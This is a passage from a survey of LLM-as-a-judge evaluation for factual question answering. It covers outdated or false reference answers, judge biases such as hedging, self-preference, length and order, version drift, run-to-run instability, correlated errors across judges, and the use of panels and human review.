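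To avoid these problems, Zhang and colleagues built KGQAGen, a method for generating questions from Wikidata, a large knowledge graph that volunteers keep up to date. The method starts with one entity, such as the Nobel Prize, and collects a sample of facts about it. GPT-4.1 then checks whether these facts are enough for a question that takes at least two steps to answer. If they aren't, it picks entities to explore further. Once there are enough, it writes a question, the set of answers, the supporting facts and a SPARQL query.

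A program runs the query on Wikidata and keeps the question only if the results match the model's answer set. If they don't match, a smaller model tries up to three times to repair the query. Of 15,451 generated questions, 10,787 passed. In a manual check of 300 of these, 289 (96.3%) were correct.

This is a large improvement, and it is easy to maintain because anyone can rerun the queries as Wikidata changes. But the query only shows that an answer agrees with Wikidata, so the references still contain Wikidata's errors and gaps. The dataset is also of limited use for testing how metrics handle lists, because 84.5% of its questions have a single answer.

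Zhang and colleagues also changed the scoring. When an answer fails exact match, GPT-4o-mini checks whether it means the same as a reference. This raised GPT-4.1's F1 from 48.0% to 57.7%, so even with much better references, exact match alone would have understated the score by nearly ten points.

### Outdated answers in other datasets

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran cite an estimate that 24% to 64% of time-sensitive questions in popular datasets have outdated answers. The estimate comes from Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*. One of their examples asks for the most populated country in the world. The dataset's answer is China, but the correct answer is now India.

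For each dataset, a language model first picked out the questions whose answers can change over time. An automated search then looked for the current answer, mainly on Wikipedia, and compared it with the dataset's answer. As of July 19, 2025, the two differed for the following shares of time-sensitive questions:

| Dataset | Released | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.2% |
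| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9% |
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.8% |

These percentages cover only time-sensitive questions, so the outdated share of each whole dataset is lower. They are probably too high even for those questions. In a manual check of 105 search results, about one in ten misrepresented the evidence found, and such a mistake will usually count as an outdated reference. The 64% figure for BoolQ is especially hard to believe. Its questions are yes-or-no, so even random answers would disagree with the references only about half the time, and it seems unlikely that 64% of the true answers have flipped since 2019.

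Jiang and colleagues also measured how often a model gives the current answer but is marked wrong because the reference differs. This happened on 17% to 24% of time-sensitive questions for GPT-4o-mini, and on 8% to 22% for the other seven models. GPT-4o-mini's figure on Natural Questions, 24.1%, is almost the same as the share of questions whose reference differs from the current answer. The model would therefore have given the current answer to nearly all of those questions, which is surprising for a model released a year before the search. GPT-4o-mini also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, so some of the apparent matches could be shared mistakes.

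The evidence from Jiang and colleagues mostly contradicts Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's claim that outdated answers inflate models' scores. In 70% of comparisons, models agreed more often with the current answer than with the dataset's, so these outdated references usually lowered their scores. Outdated references lower scores more for models with more recent knowledge, which makes progress look slower than it is.

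Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also point out that lists go out of date faster than single answers, because one change makes the whole reference wrong. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of becoming false, a list of five has a 23% chance of containing at least one false answer, and a list of ten has a 40% chance. A list can also become incomplete while everything on it stays true, as happened with the Dodgers' titles.

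They solve this by putting fixed dates in the question. "In what years between 1958 and 2018 did the Los Angeles Dodgers win the World Series?" will always have the same five answers. This wording also removes the doubt about 1955, and the answer no longer depends on where Stan Kasten works. They audited 481 ListQA questions and found errors in only eight (1.7%), mostly because of ambiguous wording. But a dataset like this can't test whether a model's information is current.

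### Checking agreement or checking truth

Depending on its prompt, a judge can check whether an answer agrees with the reference or whether the answer is true. The answer "2025" to the World Series question should fail the first check and pass the second.

Checking agreement with the dataset's answers is sometimes clearly right. In a reading-comprehension test, the model should answer from the text it is given, even if the text is old. BoolQ questions come with a passage, and Jiang and colleagues found that giving Qwen 2.5 7B the passage made it agree more with the dataset's answers than with current facts. Without the passage, it had agreed slightly more with current facts. An evaluator should count this change as a success when measuring reading, but as a failure when measuring current knowledge.

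Many judge prompts provide a reference and ask whether the answer is correct, without clear instructions for cases where the reference looks wrong. How the judge handles those cases then depends on the language model.

### What judges do with a false reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. They used about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), PopQA (mostly questions about people) and SciQ (science questions), and about 450 from FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change.

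Each question has a true reference and a false one, and a full-sentence answer matching each. For "How many UC schools are there in the United States?", the true reference is 10 and the false one is 126. The judge grades each answer against both references, giving four verdicts per question. It should accept an answer if it matches the reference in the prompt and reject it otherwise.

The false references came from two main methods. A random swap uses an answer of the same general type, such as a person or a number, from another question in the same dataset. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 writes a believable wrong answer. For example, the reference answer to a question about what Iceland is made of changes from "volcanoes" to "glaciers".

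The 13 judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models, all using OpenAI's SimpleQA template. Nearly all of them were accurate with true references, but many failed badly with false ones. These are the results for eight judges on SciQ with random swaps:

| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepted the answer matching the false reference | Rejected the true answer |
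|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |

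The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts on each answer when the reference is false. A judge that always followed the reference would score 100% in both, and one that ignored it and always judged by the true facts would score 0% in both. A judge that rejected every answer would have an accuracy of 50%.

GPT-4o's accuracy was 49.8% mostly because it rejected the false answer, which matched the reference, and usually also rejected the true one, which didn't. It tended to accept an answer only if the answer was true and matched the reference. When the reference is faulty, a judge that does this gives credit to neither an outdated model nor a well-informed one.

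The small Qwen reasoning model, by contrast, accepted 92.7% of the answers that matched the false reference, but also 76% of the true answers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally had much smaller drops than other models, but this one still dropped 40 points.

Larger models were not reliably better. On NQ-Open with random swaps, Qwen 2.5 32B lost 30 points and the 7B version lost 24. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models may rely more on their own knowledge because they have more of it.

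### Evidence that the judge's own beliefs are the cause

Lee and colleagues tested whether the judges failed because the swapped reference contradicted the judges' own answers. They asked each judge the questions directly and, when its answer differed from the dataset's, used that answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a swapped reference when it matched their own answer.

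This is good evidence, but the test also changes how plausible the reference is, because a judge's own answer is usually more plausible than a random one and may be correct. In one example, the dataset's word for the separation of church and state is "separationism" and GPT-4o's is "secularism", which is not clearly false in the way that a reference giving the University of California 126 campuses is.

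Two other tests support the same explanation. Judges did worse when the false reference named a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, than when it named an obscure one. Their performance also dropped more on FreshQA questions about facts that never change than on questions about fast-changing facts, where their training probably favors any one answer less strongly.

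Prompting helped only partly. The figures below are the drops in GPT-4o's accuracy, in percentage points, when a false reference replaced the true one:

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| Instruction to rely only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 28.4 | 9.2 |
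| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 35.0 | 2.1 |

Reasoning step by step helped with plausible false references but made GPT-4o worse with random ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all of them, GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. In one, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o noted that the answer repeated an incorrect reference, then rejected the answer because the true enemy is Shere Khan.

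### Whether a judge should override a false reference

Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge overrides the reference, because the judge's job in their study is to follow it. This makes sense for private data, fictional settings and facts newer than the judge's training data. If someone updated the World Series references to include 2025, a judge trained before that season might wrongly reject the new title. Overriding references also makes scores harder to interpret, because the standard then varies by question with what the judge learned in training. An evaluator can correct a faulty reference once for every system, but can't easily correct errors hidden in the judge model.

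On the other hand, most people who use a benchmark want to know whether a model's answers are true. Feng and colleagues found that roughly 30% of the EVOUNA answers marked wrong were true, and a judge that accepted those answers would give a more useful score.

The experiment suggests that an ordinary judge's knowledge gives little protection against outdated references and can add errors. Outdated references are usually plausible, so the plausible swaps on FreshQA are the closest match to the problem with the Dodgers' titles. On those swaps, 11 of the 13 judges rejected at least 94% of the true answers. GPT-4o rejected 99.3% of them and also rejected 20% of the answers that matched the false reference.

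It is better to judge separately whether an answer agrees with the reference and whether it is true, because a single verdict hides conflicts between the two. The second verdict should be based on retrieved facts, as in FactForm, which uses them for answers that don't match the references. When the verdicts conflict, a person can check the reference and correct any error, which gradually repairs the dataset.

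### Answers on which people can reasonably differ

Human labels can have a similar problem, because someone who has to choose "correct" or "incorrect" can sometimes defend either label. For example, a list of Dodgers titles that includes 1955 is right if the question means the whole franchise and wrong if it means only the Los Angeles years.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when researchers validate a judge on such items. Researchers usually ask each person for one label (forced choice, in the paper's terms) and then combine the labels into a single "gold" label, for example by majority vote. Guerdan and colleagues instead let each person select a response set, which contains every label that person considers reasonable.

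Forced choice loses information. Let $a$ be the share of people who think that only "correct" is reasonable, $b$ the share who think that both labels are, and $f$ the probability that someone in the second group picks "correct" when forced to choose. Ignoring careless mistakes, the share of "correct" labels is

$$a + f\,b.$$

If 60% of people choose "correct", the group may genuinely disagree ($a = 0.6$, $b = 0$), or everyone may find both labels reasonable and 60% happen to choose "correct" ($a = 0$, $b = 1$, $f = 0.6$). In the second case, a judge that chooses "incorrect" has made no mistake, but scoring against the majority label counts its verdict as an error.

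This can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. Suppose 70 of 100 answers have one clear verdict, and either verdict is reasonable for the other 30. When forced to choose, most people label all 30 "correct".

| | Right on the 70 clear answers | Verdict on the other 30 | Agreement with majority labels | Reasonable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70 | All "incorrect" | 70% | 100% |
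| Judge B | 55 | All "correct" | 85% | 85% |

The usual validation ranks judge B, which makes 15 clear mistakes, above judge A, which makes none, only because judge B resolves the unclear cases the way most people do. The correction formula and PPI++ can't solve this problem because they adjust a judge's total toward the same forced labels.

Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models on judging whether online comments were toxic. The judge chosen by common validation methods performed up to 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for several reasonable labels. The effect is probably smaller for factual questions, because people disagree more about toxicity than about whether "1963" is a correct answer. But it could matter for lists, partial answers and answers at different levels of detail, where more than one verdict is often defensible.

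Researchers can reduce the problem by adding a third label, "either is reasonable", for cases where both of the other labels apply. For factual questions, writing a more precise rule before labeling starts is often simpler. If the rule specifies whether Brooklyn titles count, a list that includes 1955 has only one correct label.

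## Biases and instability of LLM judges

An LLM judge can make mistakes even when the reference answers are complete and correct. Its verdict may depend on how an answer is phrased or which model wrote it, and may change from one run to the next. Most measurements of these errors come from preference tasks or essay grading. The same biases should usually be weaker in factual question answering, where comparing an answer such as "1988" with a reference is less subjective, but some of them still change scores.

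### Answers that hedge

A model can hedge by naming several candidates, as in "Canberra or Sydney". If the prompt only asks whether an answer matches a reference, a judge can reasonably accept this, because part of it matches. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, test how well models handle retrieved documents using a prompt of this kind, with no rule about extra candidates. They also accept any output that contains a reference without consulting a judge, so "Canberra or Sydney" would pass automatically.

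The obvious remedy is to add a rule against this to the prompt, as Goloburda and colleagues do for single-answer questions. Their judge agreed closely with a person, which shows that judges can apply such a rule. But they didn't run the judge without it, so it is unclear how many errors the rule prevents. The rule may also be too strict for some purposes, since Feng and colleagues' annotators accepted most answers of this kind.

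A model can also hedge by expressing doubt about a single answer, and here judges tend to be too strict. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this on 2,000 EVOUNA answers. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that", and people checked that the results sounded natural. The judges saw the reference answers. The table gives the results of two judges on 1,000 answers from GPT-4, of which 84.4% were correct:

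| Judge | Wording | Strict error | Lenient error | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Neutral | 5.0% | 53.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Confident | 9.9% | 38.4% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Uncertain | 52.2% | 12.8% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | Neutral | 5.2% | 32.1% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Confident | 5.6% | 26.3% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | Uncertain | 8.2% | 23.8% | 81.2% |

With the small judge, a model that expressed doubt would appear half as accurate as the same model without the doubt. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by Youden's J, fell only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.35. Mostly, it rejected more answers of both kinds. Neutral answers scored best, as confident wording didn't help either.

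The larger judge was much less sensitive, and both judges date from 2024, so the effect on a current reference-based judge is probably a few points at most. A difference that small could still decide a close comparison between a cautious model and a blunt one. Prompting models to give only the answer, as Cao and colleagues do, is the easiest way to avoid the problem.

Tone seems to matter more when the judge has no reference answer. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven language models scored confident answers to job interview questions 0.41 to 1.30 points higher than hedged versions. The largest gap came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of the bigger models. Some of the gap may reflect content, however. In one hedged answer, Big-O notation "mainly" describes an algorithm's worst case, which is a slightly different claim from the one in the confident version.

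### Preference for a judge's own answers

Researchers have often reported that judges favor their own outputs, but a judge's own answer may be better. Even a judge that picks its own answer over a better one isn't necessarily biased toward itself, because it may be unable to tell which is better. This is likely on questions that the judge answered incorrectly.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this. They take questions on which the judge's own answer $o$ is worse than a rival answer $r$. They then find another model's answer $k$ that is also worse than $r$. If $s(a, r)$ is the probability that the judge votes for answer $a$ over $r$, self-preference is the average of

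$$s(o, r) - s(k, r).$$

A judge that is merely confused will vote for both bad answers about equally often, so the difference will be close to zero. After this correction, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained across 37,448 comparisons.

The remainder varies between models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points above the control. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the probability was 62.0%, which was 19.3 points above the control. The Qwen figure comes from just 50 questions, but the larger Qwen models also exceeded the control on several datasets, so self-preference is probably real for some judges.

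An earlier paper, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a "gold" score from several other strong models. By this measure, reasoning models also favor themselves, but the gold score doesn't correct for the judge's confusion on hard questions. When Roytburg and colleagues added their control to this method, measured self-preference on the paper's instruction-following data fell by 79%.

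Raw comparisons of newer judges are just as hard to interpret. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored its own texts 1.09 points higher than other models' texts and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, but Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. But labels naming the author did bias the scores, so evaluators should remove model names from the judge's prompt.

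None of these experiments used short answers graded against a reference. In the fire-safety study, GPT-4o graded its own answers against official ones and rejected 15% of its correct answers, which does not suggest favoritism. The greater risk for factual questions is that a judge and a model from the same company make the same factual errors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied judges that graded against their own answers instead of a reference. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it accepted mistakes that it also made. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked correct answers wrong when it didn't know them. A reference removes most of this bias, but some can return if the judge relies on its own knowledge over the reference, as many did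 when Lee and colleagues replaced the references with false ones.

A judge's bias toward its own outputs can extend to those of related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this effect in panels where no judge scores itself. An easy precaution is to choose a judge from a company whose models aren't in the comparison. If every major company has a model in the comparison, it is better to measure the judge's error rates separately for each system.

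### Length and cited authority

Older judges sometimes overrated detailed, fluent answers and undervalued short, correct ones. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) found this pattern in some judges when they read samples of the errors that judges such as GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B made on factual questions.

Recent measurements show little bias toward longer answers. Norman and colleagues found a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges on preference tasks. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, had judges score individual answers from 1 to 10. They used 50 good answers and 11 altered versions of each, including a longer one. GPT-4o gave the originals an average of 9.12 and the longer versions 8.78. Most of the other judges, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also scored the longer versions slightly lower.

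Citing an authority lowered GPT-4o's scores, although people usually worry that it will raise them. Answers with a bad citation averaged 3.94, about the same as the 4.00 for answers with a factual error. That would be a severe penalty for a correct answer with a useless citation, but its exact size deserves little trust. The researchers say they kept an altered answer only if GPT-4o gave it at least 9 points, and it is hard to see how the same judge could then give such answers an average below 4.

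For short factual answers, length matters mostly because longer answers contain more claims that the judge may be unable to verify, as in the fire-safety study. The judge can be prompted to ignore correct extra details, but shortening the answers is more reliable.

LLM judges also sometimes accept answers with no real content. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, concludes that no rubric-based judge is yet robust to manipulation.

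### The order of the answer and the reference

In a preference task, a judge may favor whichever response comes first. Order should matter less in reference-based grading, because the judge scores only one answer and the prompt labels the other text as the reference, but there is little direct evidence of this. Han and colleagues averaged each judge's scores over both orders, which cancels any constant effect of order. The published kappas are for these averages, so the size of the effect can't be determined from them.

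Rerunning the same prompt can't detect position bias, because a biased judge may repeat the same verdict each time. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 on preference tasks but also a strong position bias.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a design that would be easy to adapt to factual questions. Five judges compare the same two responses under each combination of two orders and three versions of the grading criteria, which gives 30 verdicts per item. The adapted version would put the reference before the answer in half of the prompts and after it in the rest. It makes sense to try this on a few hundred answers before paying for two calls per answer on a whole benchmark, since the order may have a negligible effect.

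### Prompt wording and new versions of a judge

Some differences between prompts are deliberate. The judges in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early literacy, are allowed to accept differences in capitalization, hyphenation and spacing, but not synonyms. Most other judge prompts accept synonyms, so the same judge with the same references could mark an answer correct on one benchmark and wrong on another. Readers therefore need the prompt to interpret a published score.

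Other differences arise because the prompt leaves a case open. A judge that can only choose "correct" or "incorrect" has to force "Europe" into one of the two when the question is where the Colosseum is and the reference is "Rome". Small changes in wording can then tip the verdict. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use four labels instead: correct, incorrect, partially correct (right, but at a different level of detail) and other (no attempt, or impossible to verify). If $c$ responses to a question are correct and $i$ are incorrect, its score is

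$$\frac{c}{c+i},$$

so the last two labels don't count. They report that the "partially" label made their grader more stable in preliminary experiments, but give no figures. Leaving these responses out makes little difference in their data, where they are under 5% of the total. It would be a bad rule for questions with lists of answers, because half-complete lists would disappear from the score.

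Updating a judge to a newer version can also change how severely it grades. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of judges on essay scoring and found that severity changed in all five updates, but not in a consistent direction, even within one company. Agreement with human scores improved slightly from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell from 4.5 to 4.6 by about 0.1 on weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more.

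*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found similar changes on proposals and code reviews. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of items in one test the same score, making it nearly useless for telling them apart. It did not have this problem on code reviews, so a judge that works on one task may fail on another.

A judge that only decides whether "1988" matches "1988 World Series" has much less room to become harsher. Its decisions are likely to change on borderline cases, such as vague, partial or overly detailed answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* suggests keeping about 200 varied test items and grading them again with each new version. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, it shouldn't replace the old one. If it reorders the items more than rerunning the old judge would, the evaluator has to regrade the earlier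 systems too. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, correcting for the shift is enough. Saving every system's raw outputs makes regrading possible.

### Different verdicts on repeated runs

A language model normally chooses its next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable word. Even then, a judge's verdict on the same answer can vary between runs, because cloud services process many requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change which word is most probable.

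*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that setting the temperature to zero cut the share of verdicts that flipped between runs from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The test had just 29 questions, and one of them still had a flip rate of 50%.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on preference tasks. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable combination of judge and benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge in the study, flipped about 5% of its verdicts. Its verdict never changed on most comparisons, but on those where it changed at least once, the flip rate was about 40%.

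These flips hardly affected the main judge's rankings because they add little noise to the total score. Suppose that 25 of 500 answers are borderline, so that the judge accepts each with probability 1/2, and that its verdicts on the rest never change. The number of accepted answers then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25 \times 0.25} = 2.5$, or half a percentage point of the total score. The choice of questions produces a standard deviation of 2 points for a system with 72% accuracy, four times as much. Ayyagari likewise found that about half of the neighboring positions in the main judge's rankings were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because of the limited number of prompts.

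Factual questions with clear references should produce fewer borderline judgments. For example, rerunning ListQA's default judge barely changed any model's average score. Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times and publishing the flip rate. For a factual benchmark, five runs on a sample are probably enough to show whether the rest needs more than one run.

Lowering the temperature also doesn't fix inconsistencies that aren't caused by random sampling. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often two Qwen models gave inconsistent verdicts on pairs of responses. On its harder test set, the smaller model's rate was 0.379 at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9.

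### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

Researchers without human labels sometimes check a judge by comparing it with other judges. Cao and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which graded 610,500 answers. Pairs of judges agreed on 91.8% of answers on average. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among three or more graders, was 0.83.

Calderon and colleagues report even higher agreement. Graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same label to 98.2% of answers, and most of the remaining disagreements involved "partially" or "other". Their questions were unusually easy to grade because they had used web searches to discard any question with more than one answer and had prompted the models being tested to reply with the answer alone.

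High agreement is reassuring about random errors and unclear prompts. But suppose that two judges give yes-or-no verdicts, disagree on a share $d$ of answers, and are both wrong on a share $w$. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is

$$\frac{d}{2} + w.$$

Comparing the judges gives $d$ but not $w$, because two judges can agree and both be wrong. For example, both might reject the correct answer "2025" because the dataset lists only five World Series titles.

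The 610,500 answers cover only 1,500 questions, with about 400 answers for each, because the study ran 11 models with many different sets of retrieved documents. One bad reference can therefore lead to hundreds of unanimous wrong verdicts. The total also matches the number of all answers in the main experiment, including those that contain a reference string and don't need a judge. Agreement on the remaining, harder answers is probably lower.

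The published agreement rates also imply that the three judges disagreed on about 12% of answers, or roughly 75,000. With only two possible verdicts, each disagreement left one judge outvoted. Claude Haiku 4.5 was outvoted on about 7% of all answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 3% and GPT-5-mini on 2.5%, so most disagreements ended with the other two overruling Claude Haiku. Cao and colleagues call agreement a "proxy measure" of quality, but they report no human verdicts on the disputed answers, so it isn't known which side was right.

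### Evidence that models share errors

If different models made unrelated mistakes, $w$ would be tiny and agreement would be good evidence of accuracy. Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test whether models' mistakes are related. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Better judges may therefore be less independent of each other.

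*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

These models were answering questions, though, and a judge with a reference has an easier job. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, comes closer to grading. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label of 100 people served as the correct one. The average correlation $\bar\phi$ between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that $k$ such judges are worth is

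$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.2.$$

The value can't exceed $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6, however many judges of this kind a panel has. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9% of those verdicts were wrong.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and the judges had no reference answers, so both the error rates and the shared errors are probably higher than in factual question answering. In a test with references, the references themselves are probably the main source of shared errors. During development of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, for example, many models kept giving a valid synonym that wasn't on the list of accepted answers. The benchmark's prompt forbids synonyms, so three judges from three companies would all have rejected it.

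### Panels and tie-breakers

Averaging removes errors that differ between the verdicts being averaged. Averaging several runs of one judge cancels random flips, and grading in both orders cancels a constant effect of order. A panel of different models dilutes the habits of any one judge, such as unusual strictness or a preference for its own family. Feng and colleagues point out that averaging can't remove errors that the judges share. These include gaps in the references, false beliefs that many models hold, and rules missing from the prompt they all receive.

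Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. This comparison is somewhat unfair to panels, because nobody can identify the best judge without human labels. The average member was right on only 67.5% of items in the first dataset, so a panel is a sensible choice for someone who has no labels. Collecting a few hundred labels would probably help more than adding eight judges.

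Panels may work better for essays. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study in which three models together agreed with expert marks more closely than the best of the three did alone, by up to 0.15 in weighted kappa. Essay scores have many levels, so overly harsh and overly generous judges can offset each other. There is less room for this when the only verdicts are right and wrong.

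Badshah and Sajjad propose a kind of panel that needs fewer calls, which they have also called CLEV. Two judges grade every answer, and a third grades only those on which they disagree. With yes-or-no verdicts, this always gives the same result as a majority vote of all three. If the first two judges disagree on 20% of answers, the method takes 2.2 calls per answer instead of 3.

They tested it on factual questions with references, using Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B as the first two judges and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the third. Three graduate students gave the human verdicts. The method had a higher kappa with the human majority than any single judge in all 16 combinations of model and dataset in the main results. On Llama's answers to Natural Questions, for example, its kappa was 0.93, while the three judges individually scored 0.74 to 0.83.

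This result is much better than Kohli's, probably because these older judges each made many careless errors that the others didn't share. For example, Mistral 7B rejected the answer "Hermann Müller", which matched the reference, and invented a reason. Current judges make fewer such errors, so a panel has less to fix. The human graders also compared answers with the references, so the test couldn't detect errors that came from the references.

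The two main judges disagreed on up to 44% of answers in FreshQA, where many of the correct answers change over time. When they disagree this often, the third judge decides a large share of the final verdicts, so it makes little sense to use a weak one.

### Human review of disputed answers

A team can also send split votes to people instead of to another model. How much this helps depends on how many errors the judges share. Suppose that three judges are each wrong on 8% of answers, and that people always decide correctly:

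| | No shared causes of error | Half of each judge's errors shared by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of one judge | 8% | 8% |
| Error rate of the majority vote | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Answers with a split vote | 22% | 12% |
| Error rate if people decide all split votes | 0.05% | 4.0% |

When judges share errors, having people grade the 12% of answers on which the judges disagree lowers the error rate by only half a percentage point more than the majority vote does. The remaining errors are all in the unanimous verdicts, so people should also check a random sample of those.

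In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose screening judges automatically before human grading. The automatic checks rule out judges with unusable scores, low similarity to other judges or signs of family bias. Experts then grade answers without seeing the remaining judges' scores. This saves expert time, but screening for similarity could eliminate a judge that is right when the others are wrong. The team hasn't yet carried out the expert stage, so it is unknown whether the process selects accurate judges.

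The missing synonyms in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* suggest an easier way to find some shared errors. If many models give the same answer and every judge rejects it, the reference list may be incomplete. Models also often choose the same wrong option, so the answer could be a common mistake, and a person has to look it up before adding it to the list. One check can correct the verdicts on every model that gave the answer.
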